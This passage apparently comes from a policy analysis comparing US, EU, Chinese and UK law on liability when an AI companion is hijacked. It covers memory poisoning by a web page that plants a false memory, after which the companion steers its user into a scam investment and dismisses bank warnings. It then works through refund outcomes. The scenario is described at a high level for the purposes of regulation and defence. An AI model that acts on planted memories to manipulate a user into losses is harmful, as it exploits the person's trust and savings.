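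The bill also bars the assistant from using health information or personal matters that it acquired from the user more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. This would make it harder for a hijacked assistant to exploit a teenager's old confidences. But the bill doesn't restrict storing those confidences, so a thief could still read them. A false memory from a web page might also escape the rule, because the assistant didn't acquire it from the user. Since the bill regulates the assistant's design features, an operator could also argue that it doesn't cover words planted by an attacker.

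Colorado's attorney general has proposed rules that could address security more directly. Regulators would judge whether a company took "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from simulating emotional dependence with minors, partly by how well it tested and monitored its safeguards. A regulator could reasonably ask whether those tests included an attacker, though the proposal, as Tobey and colleagues describe it, doesn't mention one.

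### Laws that can apply to outside attacks

The FTC's general power over unfair practices is more useful against outside attacks than any of the laws on AI companions. In September 2025, the agency also ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children and teenagers. That inquiry was about harm from the products themselves and created no new security duty.

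The EU AI Act bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm. A criminal who used a hijacked companion in this way could break the ban. It is less clear whether the deployer would also break it. Under one of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, regulators can't presume that a company intended the distortion if it came from outside factors that the company could not reasonably foresee or control. Researchers have published so many attacks on assistants' memories that a deployer would struggle to call them unforeseeable. The Act's explicit cybersecurity duties cover high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models, but most companions are not high-risk.

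The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, and an outsider's part in an attack doesn't reduce the company's liability. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, which would help a user who can't see how a false memory got into the system.

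These rules still do little for someone who has lost their savings. They cover death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of personal data, but not purely financial loss. A user who developed medically recognized depression after the attack could have a claim for that, and someone whose companion's memories were destroyed might recover the cost of restoring them. The money sent to the scammer would probably count as purely financial loss.

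China is the only jurisdiction here whose companion rules mention a user's financial loss. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes the measures, which took effect on July 15, 2026. A full Japanese translation, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), gives more detail on the security duties. Providers must encrypt conversations, control access to them and let users copy or delete them. They may not extract users' private information or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. If a provider discovers that a user is facing or has suffered a major loss of property, it must step in to help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

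The Chinese measures also have gaps. They require providers to protect their training data from poisoning, but have no similar rule for an assistant's memory. They exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. If no other law sets a penalty, the fine for a serious violation is at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. The measures don't provide compensation for the user.

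| Law | Self-harm or disclosure | Security against outsiders | Main enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Both | No duty of its own | Lawsuits by injured people |
| New York's first companion law | Both | None | Attorney general |
| New York's law for minors | Bans promoting self-harm or posing as human | Incidental, such as the ban on urging secrecy | Attorney general |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | No specific rule | Reasonable data security | FTC |
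| EU AI Act | Disclosure | Explicit duties only for some systems and models | Regulators |
| EU product liability rules | No specific rule | Compensation for some harm from insecure products | Lawsuits by injured people |
| China's measures | Both | Encryption, access control and help with major losses | Regulators |

The disclosure duties do little about outside attackers, because a hijacked companion is still an AI.

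### Who should pay for the loss

Since October 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment firms to refund many victims of authorized push payment scams, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The victim's bank normally pays within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100.

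A bank can refuse to pay a customer who took too little care, for example by ignoring a relevant warning. It can't refuse on this ground, or deduct the £100, if the customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves. The rule excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts, so it would not cover many romance-baiting scams.

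Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compared the first year of the UK's APP scam reimbursement rule with 2023. The monthly value of APP scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, and the share of losses that victims got back rose from 54% to 65%. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026), which introduced the rule, puts the share at 88%, or £316 million over the 18 months to March 2026. Its percentage covers only claims that qualified for a refund, whereas Frontier's includes losses that the rule excludes. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) gives 97% for in-scope claims. The regulator's figure is probably lower partly because it counts some money that firms didn't have to refund, such as losses above the cap.

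The rule applied to the whole market at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. It found that fraud fell most at the firms that previously had the most, and took this as evidence that the rule worked, since those firms had the most to gain from improving. But firms with unusually high fraud might have improved somewhat anyway. The data also missed many long-running scams, the kind that most resemble a hijacked companion, because victims had not yet reported them.

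The rule's net benefit was modest at best. Subtracting £44–56 million in extra annual costs from the £73 million fall leaves £17–29 million. Frontier added £18 million for expected reductions in scams that victims had not yet reported. If the rule caused the whole £39 million rise in international scams, the result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the true effect was positive, because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

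Critics of refunds worry that people will take less care if someone else pays. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care, and the regulator saw no sign that customers had become much less cautious. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because only 24% of consumers in a survey knew about the rule, and those who didn't know about it had no reason to become less careful.

The rule leaves out the online services where many scams begin. Some people Frontier consulted argued that it therefore puts too little pressure on those best able to prevent fraud. The regulator also wants technology and telephone companies to do more. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, it promises to publish, at the end of the year, data on which platforms criminals use to reach victims.

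A similar rule for AI companions would make the deployer pay a share of the losses when an attack went through its own accounts, memories or characters. Making the receiving bank pay half gave it a reason to look for criminals among its own customers, and the same liability would give a deployer a reason to secure its memory system. The deployer should not have to pay for losses from a lookalike app it couldn't have known about. Proving which route the attacker used would be difficult. The deployer holds most of the records, so it should have to preserve them and show them to an independent investigator. Small companion companies might also need insurance, because a single attack on many users could bankrupt them.

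### One loss under two regimes

Suppose a web page plants a false memory in the companion from the invented savings case. The companion later recommends an investment platform, and its user in Britain transfers £40,000 to the platform's UK bank account. The user's bank refunds £39,900, after subtracting the £100 it may deduct. The two banks pay £19,950 each, and the deployer pays nothing. If lawmakers made the deployer share the refund equally with the banks, each of the three would pay £13,300.

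The result could change if the bank had warned the user and the companion had replied that banks say this to everyone. The bank might then refuse the refund because the user had not taken enough care. The user could answer that a divorce and a sick parent had made them vulnerable, or even that their attachment to the companion had. British policy defines a vulnerable consumer broadly, as someone whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, but it is uncertain whether attachment to an AI would count. If the user had sent the money to a cryptocurrency exchange, the banks would owe nothing, however vulnerable the user was.

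Now suppose the user lives in California and loses $40,000. The deployer has always disclosed that the companion is an AI, and it maintains and publishes the required self-harm protocol. It has followed SB 243, so the user recovers nothing under that law. Even if the deployer had forgotten to publish the protocol, that would not have caused the loss. US federal law generally requires banks to refund electronic transfers made by someone else, but not those a customer was tricked into making.

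The user could still sue the deployer for negligence, because SB 243 leaves other legal duties in place. They would have to show that the deployer failed to take reasonable care and that the false memory led to the payment. California courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases unless the two sides had a special relationship. The user's lawyer would probably argue that two years of confiding in an AI sold as a companion created such a relationship.
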